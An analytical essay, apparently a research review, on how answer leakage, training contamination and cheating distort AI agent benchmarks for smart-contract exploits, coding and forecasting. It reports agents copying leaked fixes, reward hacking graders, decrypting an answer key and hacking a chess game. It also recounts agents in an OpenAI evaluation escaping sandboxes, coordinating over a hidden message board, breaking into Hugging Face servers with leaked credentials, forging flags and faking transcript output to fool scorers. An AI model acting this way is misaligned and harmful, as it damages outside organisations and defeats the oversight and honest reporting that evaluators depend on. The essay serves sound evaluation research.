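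OpenAI acknowledges several limits of testing on an empty chain. Some tasks use mock contracts instead of the real ones, each task is limited to a single chain, and attacks that depend on precise timing are out of scope. The empty chain would also be a considerable limitation for testing price manipulation. An attacker on Ethereum can borrow from one service, distort a price on a second and take the profit from a third, but has to find all three among a vast number of contracts. On an empty chain, those services exist only if the evaluator has installed them, so an agent might reasonably guess that anything installed is part of the attack.

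OpenAI reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at exploitation, against 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. Paradigm's *Introducing EVMbench* says that the best models could exploit fewer than 20% of the critical flaws when the project began. TechInformed reported 120 flaws in all and a top score of 72.2% at the launch, while OpenAI's page now gives 117 and 71.0%. The exploit scores cover far fewer flaws than either total, since Peng and colleagues count 24 flaws across 16 exploit tasks.

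### What the model may already know

Disconnecting the agent from the internet prevents answer leakage but not training contamination, because the model may have seen the solution during training. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, raised this objection to EVMbench two weeks after its release. Most of the audit reports EVMbench draws on date from 2024 and 2025. OpenZeppelin says the training data ends in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and in August 2025 for GPT-5.2, so both models may well have been trained on many of the reports. Peng and colleagues estimate that about 36 of the 40 code collections in EVMbench predate August 2025.

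The designers put a canary string, a distinctive piece of text, in some of the test's files so that AI developers can find those files and leave them out of future training data. OpenZeppelin points out that the string can't remove audit reports that were already online.

Some EVMbench tasks are less exposed to this problem because Paradigm drew them from contracts that had not yet been released. OpenAI mentions tasks from the security review of Tempo, a blockchain for payments. But OpenZeppelin examined the audits dated after August 2025, where memorisation was least likely, and concluded that four flaws rated as high severity, all in Tempo contracts, could not be exploited. One supposedly let a user cancel the same order twice and collect two refunds. According to OpenZeppelin, the first cancellation erases the order's owner, and the contract blocks the cancellation of any order without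 an owner.

OpenZeppelin has a commercial interest because it sells audits and was developing its own AI tools, but its objections are specific enough for other programmers to check against the code. They also show an advantage of using past thefts, where nobody has to argue about whether the flaw was real.

### The real chain inside the container

Xiao, Killian and colleagues kept that advantage in SCONE-bench, a test they built in 2025 through Anthropic and the research training programme MATS. It uses 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025 on Ethereum and two compatible blockchains. For each contract, the agent gets a fork of the real chain inside its container, with the balances, exchanges and neighbouring contracts that were available to the original attacker.

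The harness also supplies the target's source code at the start, so the agent doesn't need the Etherscan access that exposed answers in the a16z test.

The fork itself is harder to judge. Xiao and colleagues give the agent a command line, Foundry's tools and the address of the local node, which is close to what Park and Gleason's agent had. They don't report a reset like the one at a16z crypto, but they describe no filter on administrative requests, so their account does not rule one out. Anthropic researchers released the harness in May 2026, so other people can inspect and test it.

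Xiao and colleagues took more explicit precautions against contamination. They looked separately at thefts that happened after the models' training data ended, which they put at June 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5 and March 2025 for the others. Across the full set of 405 problems, ten models with up to eight attempts at each problem produced exploits for 207, or 51%. Among the later thefts, three of the models together solved 19, or about 56%, and Opus 4.5 alone solved 13 of the 20 that came after its own cutoff.

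If most of the successes had come from memory, the success rate should have fallen on the later thefts, and it didn't. This is only moderate evidence, because 19 successes at a rate of 56% means there were just 34 problems, and the later ones may have been easier.

Choosing recent thefts also doesn't prevent leakage. Suppose the theft in block 1,001 from the earlier example happened last week. No current model could have learned about it in training, but an agent able to read the real block 1,001 would get the answer as easily as if the theft were five years old. Comparing old and new incidents can therefore reveal memorisation but may miss a leak completely.

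The same researchers ran another experiment with no known answer to remember or look up. They gathered 2,849 contracts that developers had put on Binance Smart Chain between April and October 2025. All had public source code, recent trading and at least $1,000 available on exchanges, and none had a known flaw. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found two new flaws, with exploits worth $3,694 in simulation. One flaw was in a function meant only to calculate a user's rewards. Because of a missing keyword, it credited the caller with extra tokens every time it ran.

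Four days after an agent found the other flaw, a real attacker found it independently and took about $1,000. This is good confirmation that the flaw was real, but it also shows why this kind of test is uncomfortable to run. The agents' two successes among 2,849 contracts don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many exploitable flaws they missed.

### An allow-list with the explorers on it

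CyberChainBench, released by Huang, Jiang and colleagues in June 2026, uses real historical data on a larger scale, with 541 incidents across nine blockchains. Agents examine contracts through seven tools, and what each agent receives depends on the task.

Agents get the hints about the type of flaw and the function containing it in the exploit task but not in the detection task. Only an agent repairing a contract gets the record of the real attack and a tool for tracing what a transaction did. Huang and colleagues enforce these limits by removing the tools a task doesn't allow from the server when the container starts. This is stricter than giving the agent every tool and asking it not to use some of them.

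A proxy then limits the container's network traffic to destinations on an allow-list. The list covers the services that run the language models, block explorers such as Etherscan for source code, and archive nodes for historical data and forks. Huang and colleagues say this setup prevents agents from touching real funds or obtaining the correct answers.

It clearly serves the first purpose, but the second is less certain. In the a16z case, future data came from two sources, a block explorer and a provider of old blocks. The CyberChainBench paper does not mention a date limit on either kind of service, or say whether the proxy blocks some types of request to approved addresses. Without a date limit or a request filter, the container could still reach services that hold a record of the attack, even with the tracing tool removed. The researchers' prompts list forbidden actions, but the published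 versions omit those lists, so readers cannot tell whether the agent was forbidden to look up later transactions.

Huang and colleagues report no agent looking up an attack, but they do report several cases of reward hacking, which means scoring in a way the task's designers did not intend. An early version of the exploit task awarded 0.3 points for a script that compiled, or was accepted by the computer as valid code. Agents collected the points by submitting empty contracts. The researchers removed the award, and a script now scores nothing unless it takes money.

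In the repair task, agents stopped the attack by making the vulnerable function reject every call, which also blocked legitimate users. So Huang and colleagues now replay legitimate past transactions as well as the attack, and give credit only if the legitimate ones still work. Under the original rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have looked like the best repairer in the study because it stopped the attack in 98.9% of cases, but it passed the full check in only 1.1%.

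These corrections make it harder to score with a worthless script or repair, but not with a copied answer. The exploit score is based on profit alone, so an agent that reproduced the thief's transaction exactly would earn full marks.

### How scores change on newer incidents

CyberChainBench gives some evidence of contamination. Of its 541 incidents, 86 date from 2025 or later. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the flaw and its location in 36.3% of the older incidents and 20.9% of the newer ones. Its exploit score fell much less, from 44.9% to 38.8%. Across the models, Huang and colleagues found that scores dropped by 12 to 16 percentage points in detection and 2 to 6 points in the other two tasks.

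They suggest that public accounts of an attack help a model identify the flaw more than they help it write working code. That is plausible, since a blog post may name the vulnerable function, but the model still has to write an exploit that runs. The newer incidents may also just be harder to diagnose, and comparing results by date cannot separate the two explanations.

The dividing line is also uncertain. Huang and colleagues treat 2025 as later than the training data of every model they tested, but OpenZeppelin's dates put the training data of two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, well into that year. Some supposedly new incidents may therefore have been in those models' training data, in which case the drop understates the effect of memory.

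Peng and colleagues used a stricter cutoff. They collected 22 thefts that happened after mid-February 2026. Nearly all of the models in the study were out by then, and the last came out on February 19. Five agents attempted each theft on a snapshot of the chain from one block before it happened. None produced a profitable exploit in 110 attempts of up to six hours each. By comparison, the best score the researchers obtained on EVMbench's exploit tasks was 61.1%.

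The fall from 61% to zero does not necessarily show what share of EVMbench scores came from memory. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of memorisation, and that their test was harder in other ways. Agents had to deal with a real chain's state, obtain the tokens needed for the attack and finish with a net profit, without hints.

In their detection results, both agents scored higher on the new incidents than on EVMbench, which counts against a simple explanation based on memory. Claude Opus 4.6 found 47.5% of the flaws in EVMbench and 13 of 20 (65%) in the new incidents. GPT-5.3-Codex, at its high reasoning setting, rose from 22.5% to 59.1%. If familiarity with old audit reports had been the main influence, scores should have been lower on the new incidents. The tasks differ, since each incident has one flaw to find and an EVMbench task may have several. Even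 so, the agents could often recognise a flaw they had never read about and still fail to profit from it, much as Park and Gleason observed in their own failed cases.

The failure of all 110 attempts on Peng and colleagues' snapshots is also some evidence against leakage. Park and Gleason's agent succeeded in half its cases when it had open access to Etherscan. If the snapshots had exposed the real attacks in a similarly convenient form, at least a few of the attempts would probably have worked.

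### The 10% baseline is out of date

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported very different results in May. The team updated SCONE-bench with 12 exploits reported after January 1, 2026, by which time the training data of every model they tested had ended. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then available only to selected organisations, exploited all 12 within eight attempts each. Its simulated takings were $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model's.

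The model was not the only difference between these results and the 110 failures only weeks earlier. Peng and colleagues gave most configurations one attempt, while Cheng and colleagues allowed eight, and the two groups used different incidents. Starting funds also mattered, because in the original SCONE-bench the agent begins with a million ether or the equivalent currency on another chain. It may therefore not need to arrange a flash loan, one of the steps at which Peng and colleagues' agents failed.

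Cheng and colleagues also found a large improvement outside blockchains. On a test built from 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome, Mythos Preview gained full control of the program in 21 cases. None of the other models did so with the same tools. This makes it unlikely that the SCONE-bench result came only from a peculiarity of the forked chain.

Park and Gleason's 10% baseline is therefore weak evidence of what agents can do now. It is GPT-5.4's result on 20 cases of one difficult type of attack. In an update to their post, Park and Gleason noted that Mythos Preview had been announced and said they planned to test it once they had access.

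The table compares the designs on realism and on the two ways an answer can reach the agent.

| Test | Realism | Answer leakage | Training contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVMbench, OpenAI and Paradigm | Limited: an empty local chain, with some mock contracts | Well protected: no internet access, no real history and a filter on requests to the node | Likely for most tasks, less so for those from unreleased contracts |
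| SCONE-bench, full set, Xiao and colleagues | High: a fork of the real chain | Partly protected: source code comes with the task, but the published account describes no filter on the node | Possible for many of the 405 contracts |
| SCONE-bench, 12 incidents of 2026, Cheng and colleagues | High: a fork of the real chain | No additional protection described | Unlikely, because the reports postdate the training data |
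| 2,849 recent contracts, Xiao and colleagues | High, but with no way to count missed flaws | No known answer to find | No known answer to remember |
| CyberChainBench, Huang and colleagues | High: historical data from nine chains | Uncertain: tools vary by task, but explorers and archive nodes stay reachable with no stated date limit | Likely for older incidents, less so for the 86 from 2025 onward |
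| 22 incidents of 2026, Peng and colleagues | High: a snapshot from one block before each theft | No sign of a leak in 110 failed attempts | Very unlikely, because the thefts came after mid-February 2026 |

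## How much can a leaked answer change a test result?

The a16z crypto agent's score fell from 10 out of 20 cases to 2 after Park and Gleason sealed the environment. That drop is the only direct measure of the leak's effect in that test, and it comes from very few cases. Other tests built on past events have leaked their answers in much the same way, and some are large enough to show the effect more precisely.

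### What 20 cases can establish

An agent that solves 2 cases in 20 may have a true success rate of 10% on cases of that kind, or it may have been lucky or unlucky. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval. The Wilson interval, a version that works well for small samples, contains every true rate under which the observed result would be unsurprising. For n cases and an observed rate r, a true rate p belongs in the 95% interval if

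|r − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The square root is the standard deviation, which measures how far the observed rate typically falls from the true rate by chance. About 95% of the time, the observed rate is within 1.96 standard deviations of the true rate.

If the sealed agent's true rate were 30%, it would solve 6 of 20 cases on average, with a standard deviation of 2.05 cases. It solved 2, which is 1.95 standard deviations below that average, so 30% is only just inside the interval. The same check excludes true rates below about 3%. The interval runs from 30% to 70% for 10 successes in 20, and from 48% to 85% for the 14 that the agent managed with written guidance.

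The score fell from 10 in the first run to 2 in the second. Sealing the environment very probably lowered it, even though the intervals for the two runs meet at 30%. Both runs used the same 20 cases, so it is better to compare them case by case, looking only at cases whose result changed. If both successes in the sealed run were also successes in the first, eight cases went from success to failure and none went the other way. If sealing made no difference, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Park and Gleason don't list which cases succeeded, but even in the least favourable arrangement, with ten cases lost and two gained, the figure is about 4%.

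The leaked transactions may not account for all of the 40 points. Sealing also cut off the rest of the internet, so the agent may have lost some legitimate help along with the answers.

The baseline is much less certain than the fall, because one wrongly counted success would make up half of it. If the run with the reset was wrongly counted, the interval becomes 1% to 24%. An evaluator would need roughly 400 cases to measure a 10% score to within about three percentage points. Even CyberChainBench, with 541 incidents, has only about 124 that involve price manipulation.

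More cases would not have fixed the first run, however. The interval of 30% to 70% accounts for luck, but it is calculated on the assumption that each success was real. With 2,000 cases and the same open transaction list, Park and Gleason would have had a very precise estimate of how often an agent succeeds when it can look up the answer.

### Bug fixes left in the repository

Coding tests have the same weakness, and because they have hundreds of tasks, they give a better idea of its size. The best known, SWE-bench, gives an agent a real software project and a report of a bug in it, then grades the agent's repair with the tests that accompanied the original fix (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*).

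Each project comes as a repository, a folder of code that usually includes a record of every change to it. The evaluators set the code back to its state before the fix, much as Park and Gleason pinned their chain to a block before the theft. In 2025 a user pointed out on the benchmark's public issue page that the containers still held later changes, including the fixes, so an agent could read the answer without contacting anything outside its container.

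The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on the language model of that name, confirms the fault and reports that it can also affect training, since AI developers use tasks like these to train models as well as test them. In an experiment with another model, Qwen3-32B, the MiMo team found that the model tended to earn its rewards by looking at the future changes.

SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history. Its successor, SWE-Bench Pro, had the same fault. Even with the later history removed, agents could still find the fix on GitHub, the website that hosts the projects, because the projects are public. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, the AI company Poolside's account of its own tests, describes agents turning to GitHub after the company had cleaned up the local copy.

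In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an audit by the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain examined how often agents do this. An AI auditor read the transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, without knowing which attempts had passed. It judged that the model had found the fix on the public web in 57% of attempts and in the repository's history in 9%. Among the attempts that passed, 63% had retrieved the fix.

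Jain deleted the history and restricted internet access to remove the answers, then ran the tasks again. The score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the model had failed every task on which it had retrieved the fix, the score would have been about 32%. So the model could solve most of those tasks, probably around three-quarters, without the answer it had copied.

Dan and colleagues also found that a leading model copied the reference solution from GitHub word for word on 351 of the 731 tasks. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks but failed the other 114, a difference of nearly 16 points on the whole test.

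The points an agent gains from a leak therefore roughly equal the share of tasks where it copied an answer multiplied by the share of those tasks it could not have solved alone. For Dan and colleagues' model, that is 48% times 32%. If all ten first-run successes in the a16z test came from the leaked transactions, that agent copied about as often, on 50% of its tasks. It lost 40 points, compared with 16 for Dan and colleagues' model, because it could solve so few tasks alone. A leak therefore distorts results most in tests of things agents can't yet do, which are the tests people use to find out whether agents have gained a dangerous ability.

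The effect also varies widely between models. In *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, Zheng, Shang and colleagues (2026) removed the history, hid answer files that agents could reach inside the container, and blocked code-hosting sites. One of the two models below lost more than 21 points, and the other lost less than one.

| Model on SWE-Bench Pro | Study | Answers in reach | Answers removed | Fall in points |
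|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (highest effort) | Jain | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | Jain | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | Zheng and colleagues | 78.8% | 57.3% | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Zheng and colleagues | 50.0% | 49.1% | 0.9 |

An error that hit every model equally would at least leave the ranking alone. This one changes comparisons. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test, Jain found that Opus 4.8 led the older Opus 4.6 by about 15 points when both could reach the answers and by 6 when they could not. More than half of the apparent progress between the two models had come from looking things up. (Composer 2.5, which had the largest fall in Jain's study, is Cursor's own model, so the company had little to gain from publishing the figure.)

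These measurements are imperfect because blocking the web also blocks documentation that a programmer could fairly consult, and an agent's results vary somewhat from run to run. Jain adds that the size of the gap depends on the prompt, since the agent tried to retrieve answers more often when told to keep working without stopping.

Removing the fix can also leave hints behind. In one of Jain's examples, the agent tried to reproduce a fault reported in 2019 in jq, a small data-processing program, using the copy installed in its container. The container dated from after the repair, so that copy worked properly. The agent concluded that a fix already existed and went looking for it. On a forked chain, the robbed contract's later balance is a similar hint.

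New cases were still appearing in November 2026. *Maco-RL* (2026), on training agents with a mixture of tasks, reports that models recovered solutions from the version history in SWE-bench Verified, a screened version of the original test. In other environments, the models copied finished code from leftover build files and a duplicate folder. Its developers removed all of these, along with installed copies of the target projects. On Dan and colleagues' revised test, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs with an open connection. It solved 99.4% of the tasks with the connection closed, so it had little need to look up the answers, though it may remember some from training.

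### Pages written after the event

Leaked answers are harder to prevent in forecasting tests, because the agent is supposed to search for information and the evaluator has to separate the permitted pages from the forbidden ones. Waiting for real events takes months or years, so researchers use backtesting. They choose a past date, limit the system to what people knew by then, and ask about events that have happened since.

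The limit usually relies on a search engine's date filter, which can fail badly. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and restricted the results to January through September of that year. The search returned a page dated 14 January that prominently mentioned the prize. This can happen because website owners update old pages without changing the date, or because an old article may sit beside a sidebar of current headlines.

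Even a correctly dated page can leak information by appearing in search results. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, and the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic. Their strong hypothesis is that today's search engine ranks old pages by what people now find important. A forked chain doesn't have this problem, because a node returns the balance at block 1,000 regardless of which balances later turned out to matter.

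Questions can also leak their own answers. Suppose a test includes only questions that already have an answer, and one of them is "Will Sudan have a civil war before 2036?" The answer cannot be "no" yet, so a system that knows how the test was put together can deduce "yes" without knowing anything about Sudan. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset from Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in one from Tao and colleagues.

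Paleka and colleagues do not measure how much the faulty date filters raised any forecaster's score. Their examples show that the filters fail, but cannot show whether published forecasting results are slightly or badly wrong.

Filtering the search results afterwards can make the test easier than the real situation was. A filter can discard any article that plainly contains later information, but the original version of that article may have pointed towards the wrong outcome and might have misled a forecaster working at the time. Paleka and colleagues suggest searching only sources with reliable dates, such as established news sites, or keeping copies of the web from different periods. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey published in August, recommends that researchers list the leaks that remain in each test, including training contamination.

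### An answer key on the web

BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure facts online, so an evaluator can't block web access without making the task impossible. *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (March 2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, reports that the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. The entry is a short AI-generated summary and a weak source for details.

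The corrected scores are better supported. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 attributes them, in its list of changes, to a better method of detecting cheating, which flagged "unintended solutions" that an earlier check had missed. It does not separate decrypted answers from simpler leaks. In the best single-agent run, Anthropic found three more such solutions and marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

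Three answers changed the score by only 0.24 points because the test is large (about 1,250 questions, judging by that change). In a test of 20 cases, three wrongly counted successes would have added 15 points.

For a second set-up, in which several agents worked together, Anthropic instead blocked the leaking pages and ran the 11 flagged questions again. The agents still answered 8 of them correctly, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it almost four times as much. When Anthropic made the same correction for a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only 5 of 11 answers were still correct.

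### Exploits that used a different flaw

An agent can also succeed by an unplanned route without copying anything. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) count such cases separately in *ExploitGym*, a test of whether agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks. They built the test from 898 real flaws that developers had already repaired: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript, and 193 in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

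For each task, the agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent must use these to build an attack that runs unauthorized code. To prove that it succeeded, it submits a flag, a new secret value that the harness generates and stores where only a successful attack could reach it. The agent cannot find the flag online or remember it from training, so a correct flag shows that some attack worked.

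A correct flag does not show which attack worked, so Wang and colleagues added a second stage. Another AI agent reads the transcript and the finished exploit and decides whether the attack used the flaw named in the task. Attacks through an easier flaw and copies of known public exploits fail this stage. The table gives both counts for a two-hour limit with standard defences switched off.

| Model | Flags captured | Captured through the intended flaw | Share |
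|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 78% |

The choice of count affects how far apart the models seem. Mythos Preview captured about six times as many flags as Opus 4.6, but had more than ten times as many successes through the intended flaw. GPT-5.5 was close behind Mythos Preview on flags but well behind on successes through the intended flaw.

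Most of the difference between the two columns does not look like cheating. In the transcripts they inspected, Wang and colleagues usually found that the agent had noticed a more useful flaw near the one it was studying and switched to it. Less often, it decided that the given flaw was unusable and searched the program for another. Finding and exploiting an unlisted flaw is arguably the more alarming skill, so the 226 is more useful for judging whether an agent can break into a program. A developer who has found a particular bug and needs to know how dangerous it is would learn more from the 157. Wang and colleagues make this measure their main result because it also allows a fairer comparison, since every agent faces the same obstacle. Cheng and colleagues, who ran the tests of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 at Anthropic, publish both figures.

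The stricter count depends on the judge. Wang and colleagues compared two AI judges with human reviewers on 58 attacks. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the humans every time. One based on Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly accepted two attacks that had used an unrelated flaw. For most models they used both judges and had people review disagreements, but the runs at Anthropic used only the Claude judge. If it made mistakes at the same rate there, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes used an unrelated flaw and should not be in the stricter count. Two mistakes are too few to make that estimate reliable, but Mythos Preview would still lead even if the number were a few times higher.

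### Success, failure or neither

When evaluators find a run in which the agent cheated, they have to decide how to score it. Their choice can change the result a lot. Suppose that all ten successes in the first a16z run were copied. Counting them as successes gives the agent a score of 50%. Counting them as failures gives 0%, and so does dropping them, because the ten remaining cases were all failures. The agent scored 10% in the sealed run, which none of the three methods would have predicted.

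If a copied answer counts as a success, the agent gets credit for an ability it has not shown. The score then partly measures how leaky the test environment was, and it will fall when somebody fixes the leak, even if the agent has not changed.

Testers usually score a copied answer as a failure, which gives the agent no credit for cheating. But this treats an agent that didn't solve the problem as one that couldn't have, and re-runs show that this is often wrong. In Dan and colleagues' test, agents without access to GitHub still solved two-thirds of the problems whose solutions they had copied. When Anthropic re-ran 22 flagged BrowseComp problems, the agent still solved 13. In a test of dangerous abilities, underestimating the agent is the unsafe kind of error. ExploitGym's stricter count has a milder form of the same problem, because an agent that took an easier route to the flag may also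 have been able to take the intended one.

Leaving the run out is neutral only if agents cheat equally often on easy and hard tasks. Park and Gleason's agent reset its node while it was struggling with bytecode. If that is typical, discarding such runs removes mostly hard cases and makes the agent look better than it is. It also leaves less data.

All three treatments appear in an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR reports an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR considers it cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden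 source code that set out the expected answer.

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which put the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the runs with cheating as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Discarding those runs gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

The results are so far apart because few tasks are long enough to measure a model this capable. In January METR (2026) had raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and had changed or removed some tasks that were easy to cheat on. According to the technology news site The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. A few cheating runs on the longest tasks can therefore determine the estimate, and discarding them left METR with no data on several of those tasks.

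METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. To judge whether the model was far ahead of its rivals, it relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that it was not. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

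## Where else have agents gone round the limits of a test?

The cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol mattered because it distorted a measurement. The consequences went further in other tests. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute each found that agents being tested had acted against real organisations or people outside the test. Milder cases had been public for almost two years by then.

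### An early case

OpenAI described a case in September 2024, in the system card (a safety report that accompanies a new model) for o1-preview. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model had to break into a target computer and retrieve a flag, but a bug had kept the target from starting. The model searched the network and found that, because of a configuration mistake, it could reach the service that manages the test's containers. It first used this service to try to find out why the target wasn't running. When that failed, it started a new copy of the target with an instruction to print the flag, and read the flag from the output.

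OpenAI considered the behaviour harmless and close to ordinary troubleshooting. It also noted that the model had gained extra access once its task proved impossible, and had used it to reach the goal in an unexpected way. When the a16z agent was stuck on bytecode, it too sent administrative requests to a service that would accept them from anyone who could reach it.

In *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, Ward (2026) describes a later experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a chess program too strong for them to beat. The model o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36% of its 123 runs. OpenAI's newer o3 hacked it in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board, and never won fairly. These models went round the rules of chess, and the effects stayed inside the game.

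### What an agent can learn from inside

The a16z agent learned its provider's address and access key by reading the node's configuration. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* shows that an agent may find much more when someone tells it to look. In the paper's experiment, OpenClaw, an agent with almost no network access, identified the institute and one of its staff.

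Most of the clues were incidental. The staff member's name came from a username in the container's network settings, and the institute's name appeared in security certificates. One request to an internal service returned the names of more than a thousand customised models. The agent used these names to work out what AISI had been researching and in what order.

AISI tried to close the gaps after each round, but the agent kept recovering the same information in other ways. When AISI added a proxy to hide its internal addresses, the agent connected directly to other services and found the institute's name in their certificates.

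The agent also concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. That could affect results, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently, perhaps by deliberately doing badly. Removing every clue might not help, since AISI points out that an unusually empty environment is itself a sign of a test. AISI had asked for this exploration, so the experiment is evidence of what an agent can learn, but weak evidence of how often agents explore unprompted.

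### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case began with ExploitGym, a test that Wang and colleagues built to see whether agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks. In July 2026 OpenAI was running it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it did not intend to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were supposed to work without internet access. They could install software packages (ready-made pieces of code) from a store called Artifactory, which OpenAI ran on its own network. The store had internet access so that it could fetch the packages.

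Agents had been misusing the store during training since May. On May 12 an agent that needed a missing file left a note there for any other agent that might have it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the store became a message board. By May 26 agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and on June 26 some gained administrator access to the store. Their traffic knocked it out of service on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the message board, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

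The board was back a day later, after an agent found that it could write messages in folder names. On July 9 two agents took control of the virtual machines surrounding their sandboxes. OpenAI's network controls then blocked one of the agents from the internet, but it got out through further weaknesses in the store. This was an escape even by AISI's narrow definition, because the agents had left the environment where their code was meant to run.

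The agents expected to find material about their test at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On July 10 an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them to the board. The next day agents used them, along with flaws unknown to the company, to run commands on its servers. Within 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. OpenAI says its agents ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied private data, including files from another cybersecurity test.

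Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on July 20 and made its involvement public on July 21. By the time OpenAI made the link, the agents had also gained administrator control of one of its internal research clusters. OpenAI says that none of its own customer data was affected. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot".

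On August 26, the same day OpenAI released its technical report, METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which shows the scale more clearly. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

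The agents divided up the work. One, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number, sent out hundreds of assignments, and some recipients passed parts of their work on to others. Some experiments were likely to ruin the chances of the agent that tried them, so recruiter agents looked for others with little computing budget left and pressed them to take the risk for the group. An isolated agent could not have run such experiments, so failing to keep the agents apart probably did as much damage as failing to keep them offline.

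### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI and METR agree that the agents were trying to pass their test, but they give different reasons for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said in its first statement that the models wanted to obtain "test solutions" (quoted in Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*), and its technical report likewise describes agents looking for solutions online. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked.

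METR explains that the flags are meant to prove that an attack succeeded. Within hours of setting up the board, however, agents had worked out how the software generates its flags and could produce the right one for any task, so a correct flag in OpenAI's set-up did not prove that an attack had succeeded.

The agents did not simply submit these flags, because some had read the ExploitGym paper and expected to fail its second check, which tests whether an attack used the intended flaw. Many had tasks that were probably impossible to solve the intended way, so they looked for a general method of deceiving the scorer. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked.

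OpenAI had never switched on the second check. The flags the agents already held would have passed, and the attack on Hugging Face could not have raised their scores.

METR's version is more convincing on this point because it explains why agents kept attacking after they had the flags. OpenAI's own summary supports it, reporting that in many cases agents had found the correct flag days earlier and continued because of what they believed about the scorer. The two accounts are compatible if some agents wanted solutions and others wanted information about scoring. The difference matters to evaluators because removing every solution from the internet would not have stopped an agent that was studying the scorer.

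Some agents also developed a way to make their transcripts show one command while the computer ran another. METR found clear signs of this in 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined. All the examples it noticed were small trials, though it accepts that it may have missed subtler ones. Agents that explained their reasons said they wanted to fool the automated scorer and did not mention human readers. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR states that substituted outputs did appear in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, and the published accounts do not resolve the discrepancy.

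METR's investigation had limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They could not run the research model that led the attack. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, although METR says this removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. The estimates of 1,200 and 700 agents are therefore good guides to the scale but not exact.

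### Other ways past a restricted connection

Kahn and Forlini mention that the same research model had broken out of OpenAI's sandboxes in earlier tests, without attacking another company. They also cite Anthropic's earlier report that a Mythos model gained internet access during a safety test and emailed a researcher.

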